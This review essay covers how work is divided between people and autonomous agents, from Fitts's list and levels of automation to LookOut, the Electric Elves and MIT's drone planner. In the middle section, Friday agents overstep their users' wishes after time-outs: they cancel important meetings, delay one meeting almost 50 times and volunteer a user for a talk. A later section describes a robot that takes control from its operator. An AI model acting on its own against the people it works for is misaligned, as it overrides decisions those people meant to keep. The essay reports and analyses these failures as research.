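# When an autonomous agent should take or suggest a task in a human-machine team

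## How work is divided between people and autonomous agents

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that pursue a shared goal and depend on one another's work. Some of the machines are agents, which are software systems or robots that can choose and carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction. The operator is the person who does or supervises the team's tasks. Much of the research on such teams concerns task allocation, which means deciding which member of the team does which task. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies with human participants, published from 2007 to 2024, and finds that they concentrate on roles, coordination, delegation and shared understanding of the task. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) still lists role allocation among the field's key challenges.

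Agents are harder for an operator to predict than older automation. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that flies as a pilot's wingman. The pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, and can easily check the result. With the drone, the pilot has to give up some control and trust it to help when needed.

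### One search area, four options

Suppose one operator and three drones are searching for a person lost in the hills. The agent is planning software on the operator's laptop that steers the drones. A caller reports a light in a ravine that nobody has searched. Until now, the operator has handled every new area by flying a drone there by hand.

The agent can take the task by sending drone 2 into the ravine without prior approval, and the operator learns of it from the map. It can suggest the task by showing "drone 2 to the ravine" on the screen and waiting for the operator to decide. It can ask a question whose answer would change the plan, such as whether the caller saw the light before or after dark. Or it can leave the ravine to the operator and keep the drones on their current areas.

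Discussions of such cases often conflate three questions: who does the task, who proposes the allocation, and who has the authority, meaning the right to make it final. Drone 2 may end up in the ravine because the software proposed it and the operator agreed, or because the operator drew the ravine on the map and the software picked the drone. In both cases drone 2 does the searching, so an outsider who hears the team called "autonomous" learns very little about who was in charge. The software might even have authority over the operator's own work. If it allocates the operator the task of checking drone 3's pictures, and that allocation is final without anyone's approval, this is direct assignment.

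### Allocation as an assignment problem

Engineers usually treat the division of work as an assignment problem. They list the performers and the tasks, estimate how well each performer would do each task, and look for the best matching. The scores below are invented for the search example, and 10 is the best score.

| | Search the ravine | Search the meadow | Search the forest edge | Check a blurred picture |
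|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Drone 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Drone 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Operator | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The score of performer i on task j is v(i, j), and x(i, j) is 1 if performer i gets task j and 0 otherwise. The problem is to choose the x's that maximize the sum of v(i, j) × x(i, j) over all pairs, while giving every performer exactly one task and every task exactly one performer. With four performers and four tasks, there are 24 possible matchings.

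Picking the highest score first does not always give the highest total. Drone 1 has the best score for the ravine, but sending it there leaves drone 2 with the meadow, for a total of 9 + 4 + 6 + 9 = 28. Keeping drone 1 over the meadow and sending drone 2 to the ravine gives 8 + 8 + 6 + 9 = 31, the highest possible. Planning software has an advantage here because a busy operator may well miss this option.

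However, the table has no column for workload, the demand that tasks place on the operator's limited attention and effort. The operator's 9 for checking pictures may be only a 3 if two ground teams are calling on the radio at the same time. The table also leaves out skill. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and the same could happen to an operator who never flies a drone by hand.

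Ali, Tilbury and Robert (2022), in *Considerations for Task Allocation in Human-Robot Teams*, describe further gaps. Capabilities change with practice and fatigue, and nobody knows them when a team is new. Their method treats a teammate's capability as a range of possible values and narrows the range after each success or failure. People also have preferences. For example, a hospital worker may want to make some of the deliveries that a robot usually makes, for a change of pace. An allocation that looks unfair can cause frustration, which can harm the work. Engineers could include some of these factors in the scores as penalties, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give the operator's preference.

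### Fitts's list

Fitts and nine other psychologists asked what people and machines should each do in American air traffic control, and drew up two lists. They wrote that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Later researchers nicknamed the lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

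The psychologists called some of their statements little better than informed opinion, and said that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They had listed pattern recognition as a strength of people, but Wang and colleagues now list large-scale pattern recognition as a strength of agents, and contextual understanding, ethical judgment and adaptive reasoning under uncertainty as strengths of people.

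Other parts of the 1951 report have held up better than the list. Fitts and colleagues argued that machines should monitor people rather than the reverse, because people grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to dispute this. Fitts and colleagues also proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. In the drone search, this rule could support leaving the decision to the software, which has the battery levels and positions, or to the operator, who has spoken to the caller.

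### Levels and stages of automation

A list of strengths gives only a yes or no for each task, without covering the ways a person and a machine can share it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Most later researchers use the wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which is paraphrased below.

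| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
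| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At level 5, called management by consent, the agent acts only after the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects in time. If the operator is too busy to answer, drone 2 stays where it is under management by consent but leaves for the ravine under management by exception, perhaps before the operator has read the message. Researchers have compared the two levels in experiments with operators controlling several drones. The scale has no level for asking the operator a question, although an agent at almost any level could ask one.

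Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that one number cannot describe a whole system, so they divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For example, the drones' cameras may gather pictures without the operator's help, and software may mark the warm spots in them. The operator alone may then choose the next area, and the drone flies there by itself. The designer chooses a level for each stage by considering its likely effects on the operator. In their view, automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it.

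Some experimental evidence supports treating the stages separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a simulated control task that thirty people performed at various levels of automation, with several failures during the task. Automating the execution of actions helped performance most, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and improved situation awareness (knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to come next), but it improved performance only slightly.

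In the experiment, performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. A computer's suggestions may therefore do harm.

It is less clear how far such findings apply outside the laboratory. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and real life is frustrating. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real operating environments. The levels remain useful as a vocabulary, but they deserve more caution as a way to predict what an operator will do in the field.

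### Can anyone divide the work at all?

The scores in the assignment table rest on the assumption that an agent's value at one task doesn't depend on who does the others. Drone 2, for example, is worth 8 in the ravine whoever does everything else. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues deny that teamwork is like this. They compare a piece of music played as a solo and as a duet. The notes may be the same, but each player in the duet has to listen, adjust and keep time with the other. Similarly, drone 2 may be worth 8 in the ravine if the operator watches its pictures and 3 if nobody does.

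Johnson and colleagues separate an agent's capability to do a task from its authority to do it, and add a third dimension, its ability to support work that depends on others. Fitts's approach deals with capability, and the usual methods for adjusting a robot's autonomy deal with authority. The third dimension includes what they call soft dependencies, which are optional help with a task, such as a message that it has started to rain. They also reject the "substitution myth" that a machine can replace a person at one activity without changing the rest of the system.

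In their preliminary study, twelve people in teams of two to eight looked for coloured blocks in nine rooms and delivered them in a set sequence. Each player could see only the contents of the current room. Updates on progress and block locations typically made up about 60% of what the players said, and the share rose as the sequence became more complex. Even a simple shared task therefore needs a lot of communication. But every player was human, so the study could not show that an agent with better teamwork skills improves a team.

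Allocation can handle dependencies that the designer knows in advance if the table has more rows. In an example from Ali and colleagues, a load weighs 50 pounds, a person can lift 20 and a robot can lift 40. A method that allows only single performers must either overload the robot or drop the task, but one that allows "person and robot together" can assign it. The same method can include rules about which tasks must come first. It works less well for the remark about rain, which nobody would list as a task. Teams still need to allocate tasks such as going to the ravine, because Johnson and colleagues themselves accept that an agent with no autonomy would be a burden on its team.

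### A test with a person and a robot on one tool

An experiment at Delft University of Technology brings the two positions together, because participants divided a job with a robot while both held the same tool. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people to remove damage from a surface, a simplified version of polishing an aircraft part. A robot arm with handlebars carried the tool over a flat screen, where the "damage" was a set of black rectangles that faded under pressure. The job had two parts, positioning the tool and pressing down. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, which the researchers called overblending.

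Each participant completed five trials under each of the four possible divisions, in an order balanced across participants. Fitts's list favours giving control of position to the person, who is adaptable, and control of force to the robot, which is steady. When the robot did both, the participant supervised and pressed a button to stop errors the researchers had built in.

| Position / force | Median time (seconds) | Median overblending (points) | Mean usefulness (−2 to 2) | Median frustration (0 to 100) | Median sense of own autonomy (1 to 21) |
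|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person / person | 110.0 | 0 | 0.18 | 24 | 20.5 |
| Person / robot | 112.9 | 21 | 1.04 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Robot / person | 109.3 | 12,368 | −0.01 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Robot / robot | 90.7 | 5,269 | 0.66 | 10 | 4.5 |

The division that Fitts's list favours clearly worked better than the opposite division. With it, participants caused less overblending, felt less frustrated and found the system more useful, while their times were about the same. Mol and colleagues suggest that when the robot sets the path, the person has to react to its movements, which is close to what the coactive designers would expect.

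But the favoured division was no faster than a person working alone, and it did not reduce overblending. Its measurable gains over manual work were lower physical demand and higher ratings. The robot's speed when it did everything is also weak evidence, because the researchers had tuned it to work near the limit of what a person could physically do.

The ratings of autonomy may matter more for the drone search. Participants lost far more of their sense of autonomy when the robot decided where the tool went than when it decided how hard to press. Mol and colleagues think that people treat the choice of place as the main part of controlling the task. If so, an operator may mind software picking the search area much more than a drone flying itself. However, polishing is very different from searching a hillside, and these were short sessions with 22 men and 4 women, who rated their autonomy on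 a new questionnaire that has not been fully validated. The researchers also fixed every division of work in advance, so nobody could propose or refuse a change.

### Trust and reliance

When an agent can propose changes, the result depends on whether the operator accepts them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's suggestion or leaving a task to it. Either can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust the planning software and still ignore it because there is no time to open the menu.

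In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop checking the automation. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

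False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often set an alarm without considering how rare the event is. Suppose the drones take 1,000 pictures and the lost person is in one of them. Software that flags 95% of pictures with a person and only 2% of empty ones will produce about 20 false alarms and, most likely, one true one. An operator who has already checked 15 false alarms, such as warm rocks, may stop looking.

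Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Calibrated reliance means relying on the agent only for tasks it does better than the operator, so the operator's trust has to vary by task. The planning software may be excellent at choosing which drone to send and poor at judging whether a caller is reliable. An operator with one general opinion of the software will trust it too little for the first task or too much for the second.

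### When the division itself changes

The best division of work may change as the operator tires and the drones run low on power. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, traces many failures of automation to designers who fixed its type and level in advance. The alternative is to let the division change during the work. In adaptive automation, the system changes its own share of the work, as when planning software begins to assign areas on its own because the operator has left three messages unanswered. In adaptable automation, the operator changes the system's share, for example by pressing a button to hand over the assigning of areas.

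An adaptive system needs a trigger for changing how work is divided. Lyons and colleagues describe systems that respond to a change in the person's state, such as bodily signs of high workload, and researchers have tested this idea on overloaded operators. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, treat classifying an operator's state as a research problem, and a wrong reading could take work from someone who was coping. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which the operator or the computer holds authority over such changes, or the two share it by making suggestions and approving each other's.

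Ali and colleagues offer a rule for choosing between these arrangements. A robot may plausibly allocate tasks when the setting is well defined and new kinds of task are not a concern. Where tasks are often new or mistakes have serious consequences, it may be better for the robot to recommend an allocation and explain it, or for a person to do all the allocating. They base this rule on the limits of allocation methods and the fact that nobody can hold a robot accountable, and they did not test it in an experiment. The rule can be hard to apply, as in the search for the lost person. The ravine is new and a life is at stake, which favours a suggestion, but the operator may need several minutes to answer.

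## Office assistants that act for their users, ask them or wait

Ali and colleagues' rule favours a suggestion when mistakes are serious, but it does not compare the harm from a mistake with the harm from a slow answer. Two office assistants built around 2000 made this comparison using explicit numbers. LookOut, a research prototype at Microsoft, helped people put appointments in their calendars. The Electric Elves, a team of agents at the University of Southern California, rescheduled meetings and chose speakers for a research group. The operator of each system was an office worker, whom the designers called the user.

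### LookOut and the value of acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut as a test of how software and people can share the initiative on a task. LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier in LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar. The developers first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from what the user did.

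LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment itself. Asking was a suggestion, because the user could accept or refuse. Even when LookOut acted, it took only part of the task, because the user could still correct the entry before saving it.

To choose between the options, LookOut compared their expected utilities. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Then:

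EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The same formula applies to suggesting the task and to leaving it alone, each with its own pair of values. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | Action wanted | Action unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Suggest | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |

Leaving the task alone and suggesting it are equally good when 1 − p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p ≈ 0.27. Suggesting and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p ≈ 0.78. The agent should therefore leave the task alone when p is below 0.27, suggest it when p is between 0.27 and 0.78, and act when p is higher.

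Now suppose that an unwanted action is worth −2, perhaps because the appointment window covers something the user is concentrating on. The expected utility of acting becomes 3p − 2, and the upper threshold rises to about 0.93. At p = 0.85, the agent would have acted before but should now suggest. (Horvitz used a scale from 0 to 1, but the thresholds stay the same if every value is shifted or stretched by the same amount, so the negative number does no harm.)

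If interruptions are so annoying that a suggestion is worth only 0.4 when the user wants the task done and 0.3 when they don't, and the other options keep their original values, the agent should never suggest. It should act if the probability that the user wants the task done is above 0.5, and leave the task alone if it is below. A user who hates interruptions may therefore get more actions without approval, unless unwanted actions annoy them just as much. Horvitz expected that they often would, and noted that an unwanted action does more harm the more deeply the user is concentrating on something else. A user in a hurry loses more when the agent fails to help, so the agent should act at a lower probability.

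Users of LookOut could set the utilities themselves or enter the two thresholds directly. Horvitz's team measured how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar by hand, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut used this curve to decide how long to wait before offering help. When it could not work out the exact time of an appointment, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing.

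If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited and then withdrew without acting. It waited longer when it calculated that the user was likely to want help. Withdrawing was a safe default for one person reading email, since nobody else was waiting. However, Horvitz reported no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so the case supports the logic of the rule better than any claim about time saved or trust gained.

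### Friday's five-minute time-out

The Electric Elves had to deal with other people who were waiting for their users. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that had run around the clock since June 2000 at the university's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had a proxy agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location through calendars, computer activity and a GPS device attached to a handheld computer. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday could ask what to do, delay the meeting, cancel it or tell the others to start without the user. It could also bid on the user's behalf in the group's auctions to decide who would give the next research talk.

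Users usually knew best whether they would attend a meeting, but they might be too busy driving or talking to someone to answer. Each minute without an answer could also waste the time of the people in the meeting room. Friday could take the decision, in the sense used for the drone search, and its choice then changed other people's schedules without their approval.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, reported that the first version of Friday used its user's answers to learn when to act. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It learned two decision trees (branching sets of if-then rules) from the answers, one to choose the action and one to choose whether to consult the user.

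Early tests went well. But when the second tree told Friday to consult the user, it waited indefinitely, and people sat in meeting rooms with no news. The researchers then added a time-out: if the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday followed the first tree and acted. Once the system was running all day, it produced four failures that Scerri and colleagues called dramatic:

- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
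- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out forced it to choose.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a time-out and a bad generalization.

The time-out shifted authority from the user to Friday, although nobody had decided that it should. A user who had told Friday to ask first had chosen management by consent. After five minutes without a reply, this became something close to management by exception, and Friday made the decisions that the user had wanted to keep. More training data might have produced better rules, as Scerri and colleagues acknowledged, but the system would have needed a very large amount of it.

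### Handing a decision over and taking it back

Waiting forever and acting after five minutes are both rigid plans. Scerri and colleagues proposed choosing among many more, which they called transfer-of-control strategies. Each is a sequence of steps that ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. Some steps give the decision to a person or an agent, and others change the team's arrangements to allow more time. H stands for the human, A for the agent and D for a change such as a delay. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide", and HDHA means "ask, postpone the meeting, keep asking, then decide".

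Their model compares strategies using four elements. Decision quality is the expected value of a decision by the user or by Friday, including the chance of an error and the harm it would do. Response probability is how likely the user is to answer by a given time. Wait cost is what the team loses by not having a decision yet, and it stops growing at a deadline. The last element is the coordination change, which causes some loss itself but reduces the wait cost that follows. For example, delaying a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start lowers the wait cost to its level 15 minutes before a meeting.

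The value of a decision at a given moment is its quality minus penalties for the wait so far and for any changes. The value of a strategy is the average of these values over all the times an answer might arrive, weighted by how likely each time is.

No strategy was best for all values of the four elements. For instance, a delay was most useful when the user was moderately likely to reply. The team didn't need the extra time if the user would almost certainly reply soon, and wasted it if the user was very unlikely to reply.

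### When to stop waiting

The simplest strategy that uses both parties is for the agent to ask the operator first and take the decision back at some time T if the operator hasn't answered. Scerri and colleagues noted that differentiating the strategy's expected utility gives the best T. The resulting formula for T is short if an operator who hasn't yet answered is equally likely to do so in any minute, and if the quality of each party's decision doesn't change over time.

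Let r be the operator's response rate, q_H and q_A the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) the wait cost. The expected value of taking the decision back at T is:

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r e^(−rt) [q_H − W(t)] dt + e^(−rT) [q_A − W(T)]

The integral covers answers that arrive before T. The last term covers the case in which no answer arrives and the agent decides. Differentiating with respect to T gives:

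V′(T) = e^(−rT) [r (q_H − q_A) − W′(T)]

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the term in brackets is positive. If W rises at an increasing rate, the agent should therefore stop waiting when W′(T), the added loss from one more minute of waiting, exceeds r (q_H − q_A). That product is the chance of an answer in the next minute times how much better the operator's decision would be than the agent's.

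Suppose that the operator's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The operator answers at a rate of 0.1 per minute, or after ten minutes on average, and a wait of t minutes lowers the decision's value by 0.02t². After t minutes, waiting one more minute loses about 0.04t and brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The loss and the gain are equal at ten minutes, so the agent should take the decision back then if the operator hasn't answered. This plan has an expected value of about 7.5, compared with 6 for acting at once and 6 for waiting indefinitely.

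A five-minute time-out would do nearly as well in this example, with an expected value of 7.2. But if the agent is likely to cancel an important meeting by mistake, so that its decision is worth −20, the expected value of the five-minute time-out falls to about −8.6, while waiting indefinitely is still worth 6. Under the rule, the agent would wait 75 minutes. This agrees with Scerri and colleagues' account of Friday's failures, in which the time-out did well when Friday's judgment was about as good as the user's and very badly when it was far worse.

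Less obviously, an agent should wait longer for a user who usually answers quickly. Users of the Electric Elves took five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer and an hour on a handheld device. With the other numbers in the first example unchanged, the agent should wait 20 minutes for the user in the office and less than two minutes for the user with the handheld.

If the penalty for waiting grows at a steady rate, the comparison gives the same result at every moment, so the agent should either act at once or leave the decision with the operator permanently. The rule also assumes that the operator's silence carries no information. But if an operator who normally answers in two minutes has been silent for ten, they are probably away, so the agent should lower its estimate of r and take the decision back sooner.

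### How Friday chose a strategy

A user may walk from the office to the car park while Friday waits, which can change the best strategy. Scerri and colleagues handled this with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities and brings a reward or penalty. Standard algorithms can then compute a policy, which gives the best action in every state. The model for each meeting had 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location, any reply, and who controlled the decision.

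The policy earned rewards when the meeting took place and when the user attended it. It incurred penalties for keeping people waiting, for rescheduling, and for contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a box on the office computer. A fourth delay to the same meeting carried an infinite penalty, so Friday could no longer repeat its earlier series of almost 50 delays. In an example policy given by Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday asks what to do if the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting. It waits when the meeting is due to start, and if the user is still missing five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

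Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of several simple strategies from their estimates of the four elements.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active role: in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active role: away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
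| Large meeting, passive role: in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive role: away from department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses in the third column come from the assumption that wait costs grow exponentially, not from measurements. Comparing the other columns is more useful. Asking first was worth much more than acting at once in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the user was so unlikely to reply that asking gained nothing.

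The policies Friday followed matched these predictions well, although they often began with a delay or two that the simpler calculation did not include. This agreement between the two calculations does not show that the estimates behind them were right.

### Seven months with the Elves

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, with totals per user ranging from fewer than 20 to more than 250. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. After the new method replaced the decision trees, none of the four kinds of failure happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

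The group also sent very few emails about late arrivals, because the agents passed on the news. Users let Friday order so many of their lunches that a local sandwich shop owner talked of marketing to computers. These signs of reliance are encouraging, but the users belonged to the research group that built the system, and the evidence on trust and workload is anecdotal. Scerri and colleagues did not compare the new method with a simpler fix, such as the old decision trees with a ban on cancelling meetings without approval, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the mathematics and how much from heavily penalising a few bad actions.

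The auctions for research talks went further than rescheduling, because they gave people work. Each user's Friday agent reported whether the user was able and willing to speak. The auctioneer agent decided when to close the bidding, and in five of seven auctions it also chose the speaker, which is direct assignment. A person chose the other two speakers in unusual circumstances, such as the arrival of a first-time visitor. One of the winners had bid as willing but not able.

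Scerri and colleagues found that they could replace the whole decision process for auctions with three lines of code that waited for the human leader and then acted. On the records of three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding at similar times. Bids arrived in much the same pattern in every auction, and the harm from waiting did not change, so an agent may need the full decision process only when response times and stakes vary a lot from one decision to the next.

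They also tested the method on randomly generated teams with 3 to 25 possible decision makers, outside the office setting. The best strategy handed the decision over more than once in 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, it was best for the agent to give the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was best to give that member a short time to answer and then act.

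In another test, as the penalty for rescheduling a meeting increased, the number of states in which Friday would ask its user rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm and Friday could act alone. When it was very high, Friday could rule out rescheduling without asking.

#### The limits that users asked for

Some users wanted guarantees that would hold whatever the calculation recommended, so Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for adding constraints. Users could forbid or require an action or a situation. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them whenever they were in the office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would always answer.

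If every action in some state was forbidden, Friday also had to avoid any earlier action that might lead to that state. Scerri and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds policies that obey all the constraints whenever such policies exist. The guarantee depends on the model including everything that can happen, which is easier to ensure for a meeting than for a search in the hills.

The researchers combined all the users' constraints, ten in total. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version of the model they tested, but still left Friday with many possible strategies. Users could say what they would not accept, but none gave anything close to a full set of instructions.

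The model did not cover some effects. Users felt they had less privacy because the system posted their locations on a web page, and storing credit card numbers for lunch orders raised security concerns. Although Friday was supposed to adapt to its users, some changed their own behavior, preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case it decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) drew lessons about privacy, social norms and adjusting autonomy in a later article, also called *Electric Elves*. They explained that the project was meant to study coordination among software agents and that these issues came up unexpectedly.

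### A robot that takes the controls

Friday took over decisions when users had not answered. A robot may also have reason to take over a task that its operator is doing badly. In *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, Jiang and Odom (2018) studied this situation for a remote-controlled robot searching for disaster victims. They cited earlier findings that human error causes half of the terminal failures of disaster robots and that operators rarely change a robot's level of autonomy even when it would help.

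At each step, the robot chose between following the operator's command and taking control. Jiang and Odom simplified a model in which an agent reasons about its partner's beliefs, replacing those beliefs with the operator's visible commands. The robot tracked how much of the surrounding area its camera had covered, whether it had found a victim, and whether the operator was searching the local area or moving on. If the operator stayed too long in one place, the robot could take over and drive towards the largest unexplored area.

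They tested the method over 30 runs with simulated operators, in a simulated area of about 60 by 60 metres with ten victims. The "novice" moved in random directions, the "expert" knew where the victims were, and the "intermediate" operator behaved like each of them half the time. Letting the robot take over significantly improved the novice's search (p = 0.0025) and the intermediate operator's (p = 0.027). It made no significant difference to the expert's search (p = 0.565), in which the robot rarely intervened.

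The experiment shows that a robot can take control more often from a weak operator than from a strong one without knowing in advance which it has. However, random driving is easy to beat, and a simulated operator cannot resent losing control or try to take it back. The model gave rewards only for finding victims, so taking control carried no penalty of its own. Jiang and Odom left trust to future work, and later researchers have built switching rules that include the operator's tendency to override the robot.

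### What designers seldom know

All these methods need numbers that are hard to get. LookOut needed the probability that a user wanted help and the value of each outcome. Friday needed the quality of its own decisions and of its user's, the likely time of a reply, and the harm done by keeping others waiting. These were easier to estimate because the same few people attended the same kinds of meeting for months, but Scerri and colleagues still used approximate values and assumed that any answer from a user would be correct. The planner in the drone search would have to estimate how much a minute's delay would harm a lost person, and how fast an operator it has never worked with will reply.

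Rough estimates are sometimes good enough. When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalties for rescheduling and waiting, small changes around the values they used hardly affected Friday's policy. The policy was much less stable when they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user, although the value they had used was in a stable range. They warned that small errors could matter more in other fields. They also treated each decision separately, but an operator with ten questions on the screen will answer each one more slowly, so an agent that asks often will get slower responses than it estimated.

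Designers of agents based on large language models face the same choice with far more kinds of task. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe it as a choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. They value silence because it lets the agent learn more and act later. They note that an agent usually cannot observe the user's goals, needs or readiness for an interruption. They also find that accuracy on recorded data does not predict whether an agent is useful in practice, which fits the history of Friday's decision trees. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) found shortcomings in current agents across 23 combinations of models and supporting software, in a simulated test lasting several days.

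Tang and colleagues' framework treats permission differently from everything else the agent has to estimate. The agent keeps a record of what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter the record. Silence and a habit of accepting similar suggestions do not change it. With such a record, Friday could cancel the weekly research meeting after a time-out only if the user had already permitted this.

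## A planner that suggests tasks to one operator of many drones

The Electric Elves usually dealt with one meeting at a time. The operator of several drones may get a new plan every 30 seconds while also identifying targets and answering messages. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this situation around 2010 with a simulation called OPS-USERS, in which one operator supervised a helicopter-like drone, a fixed-wing drone, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked the ones they found and attacked those the operator identified as hostile. The operator also had to approve every weapon launch.

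### From a proposed plan to an approved one

Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe how a plan reached the vehicles:

1. Planning software at the ground station looked for a better schedule. When it found one with a predicted score 10% above the current plan's, a button on the operator's map turned green and flashed.
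2. The operator pressed the button and saw the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy side by side. Coloured shapes showed how much area each would search and what share of the high, medium and low priority tasks it included.
3. The operator could accept the proposal, keep the current schedule, or drag a missing task into the working copy. The software then recalculated. If the vehicles lacked the time or fuel for the task, or if more important tasks left no room for it, the task popped back out.
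4. Once the operator approved a schedule, the software sent its list of tasks to the vehicles, which divided them up by auction.

In the auction, each vehicle bid the amount that a task would add to the score of its plan, and the highest bidder got the task. Suppose that searching the ravine would raise the score of drone 1's plan from 20 to 26 and drone 2's from 15 to 23. Drone 1 bids 6 and drone 2 bids 8, so drone 2 searches the ravine. The vehicles exchanged bids until no two of them claimed the same task, which took less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks.

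The operator therefore had authority over which tasks the team did, under management by consent, while the vehicles determined among themselves which vehicle did each one. They could swap tasks without the operator's approval. If the operator ignored the green button, the vehicles carried on with the last approved plan, but any new task had to wait for approval.

The operator could also help with the search. The planner divided the map into squares and estimated the probability that each one contained an undiscovered target. After a vehicle had seen a fraction f of a square, the planner multiplied that square's probability by 1 − f, so viewing half of a square with a probability of 0.2 lowered it to 0.1. Each vehicle with time to spare then chose the path most likely to reveal new targets, but it looked only four waypoints ahead because the computation grows exponentially with path length.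 So a vehicle might keep searching nearby while a more promising area farther away went unsearched. The operator could correct this by clicking on the distant area to create a search task.

### How often the planner should ask

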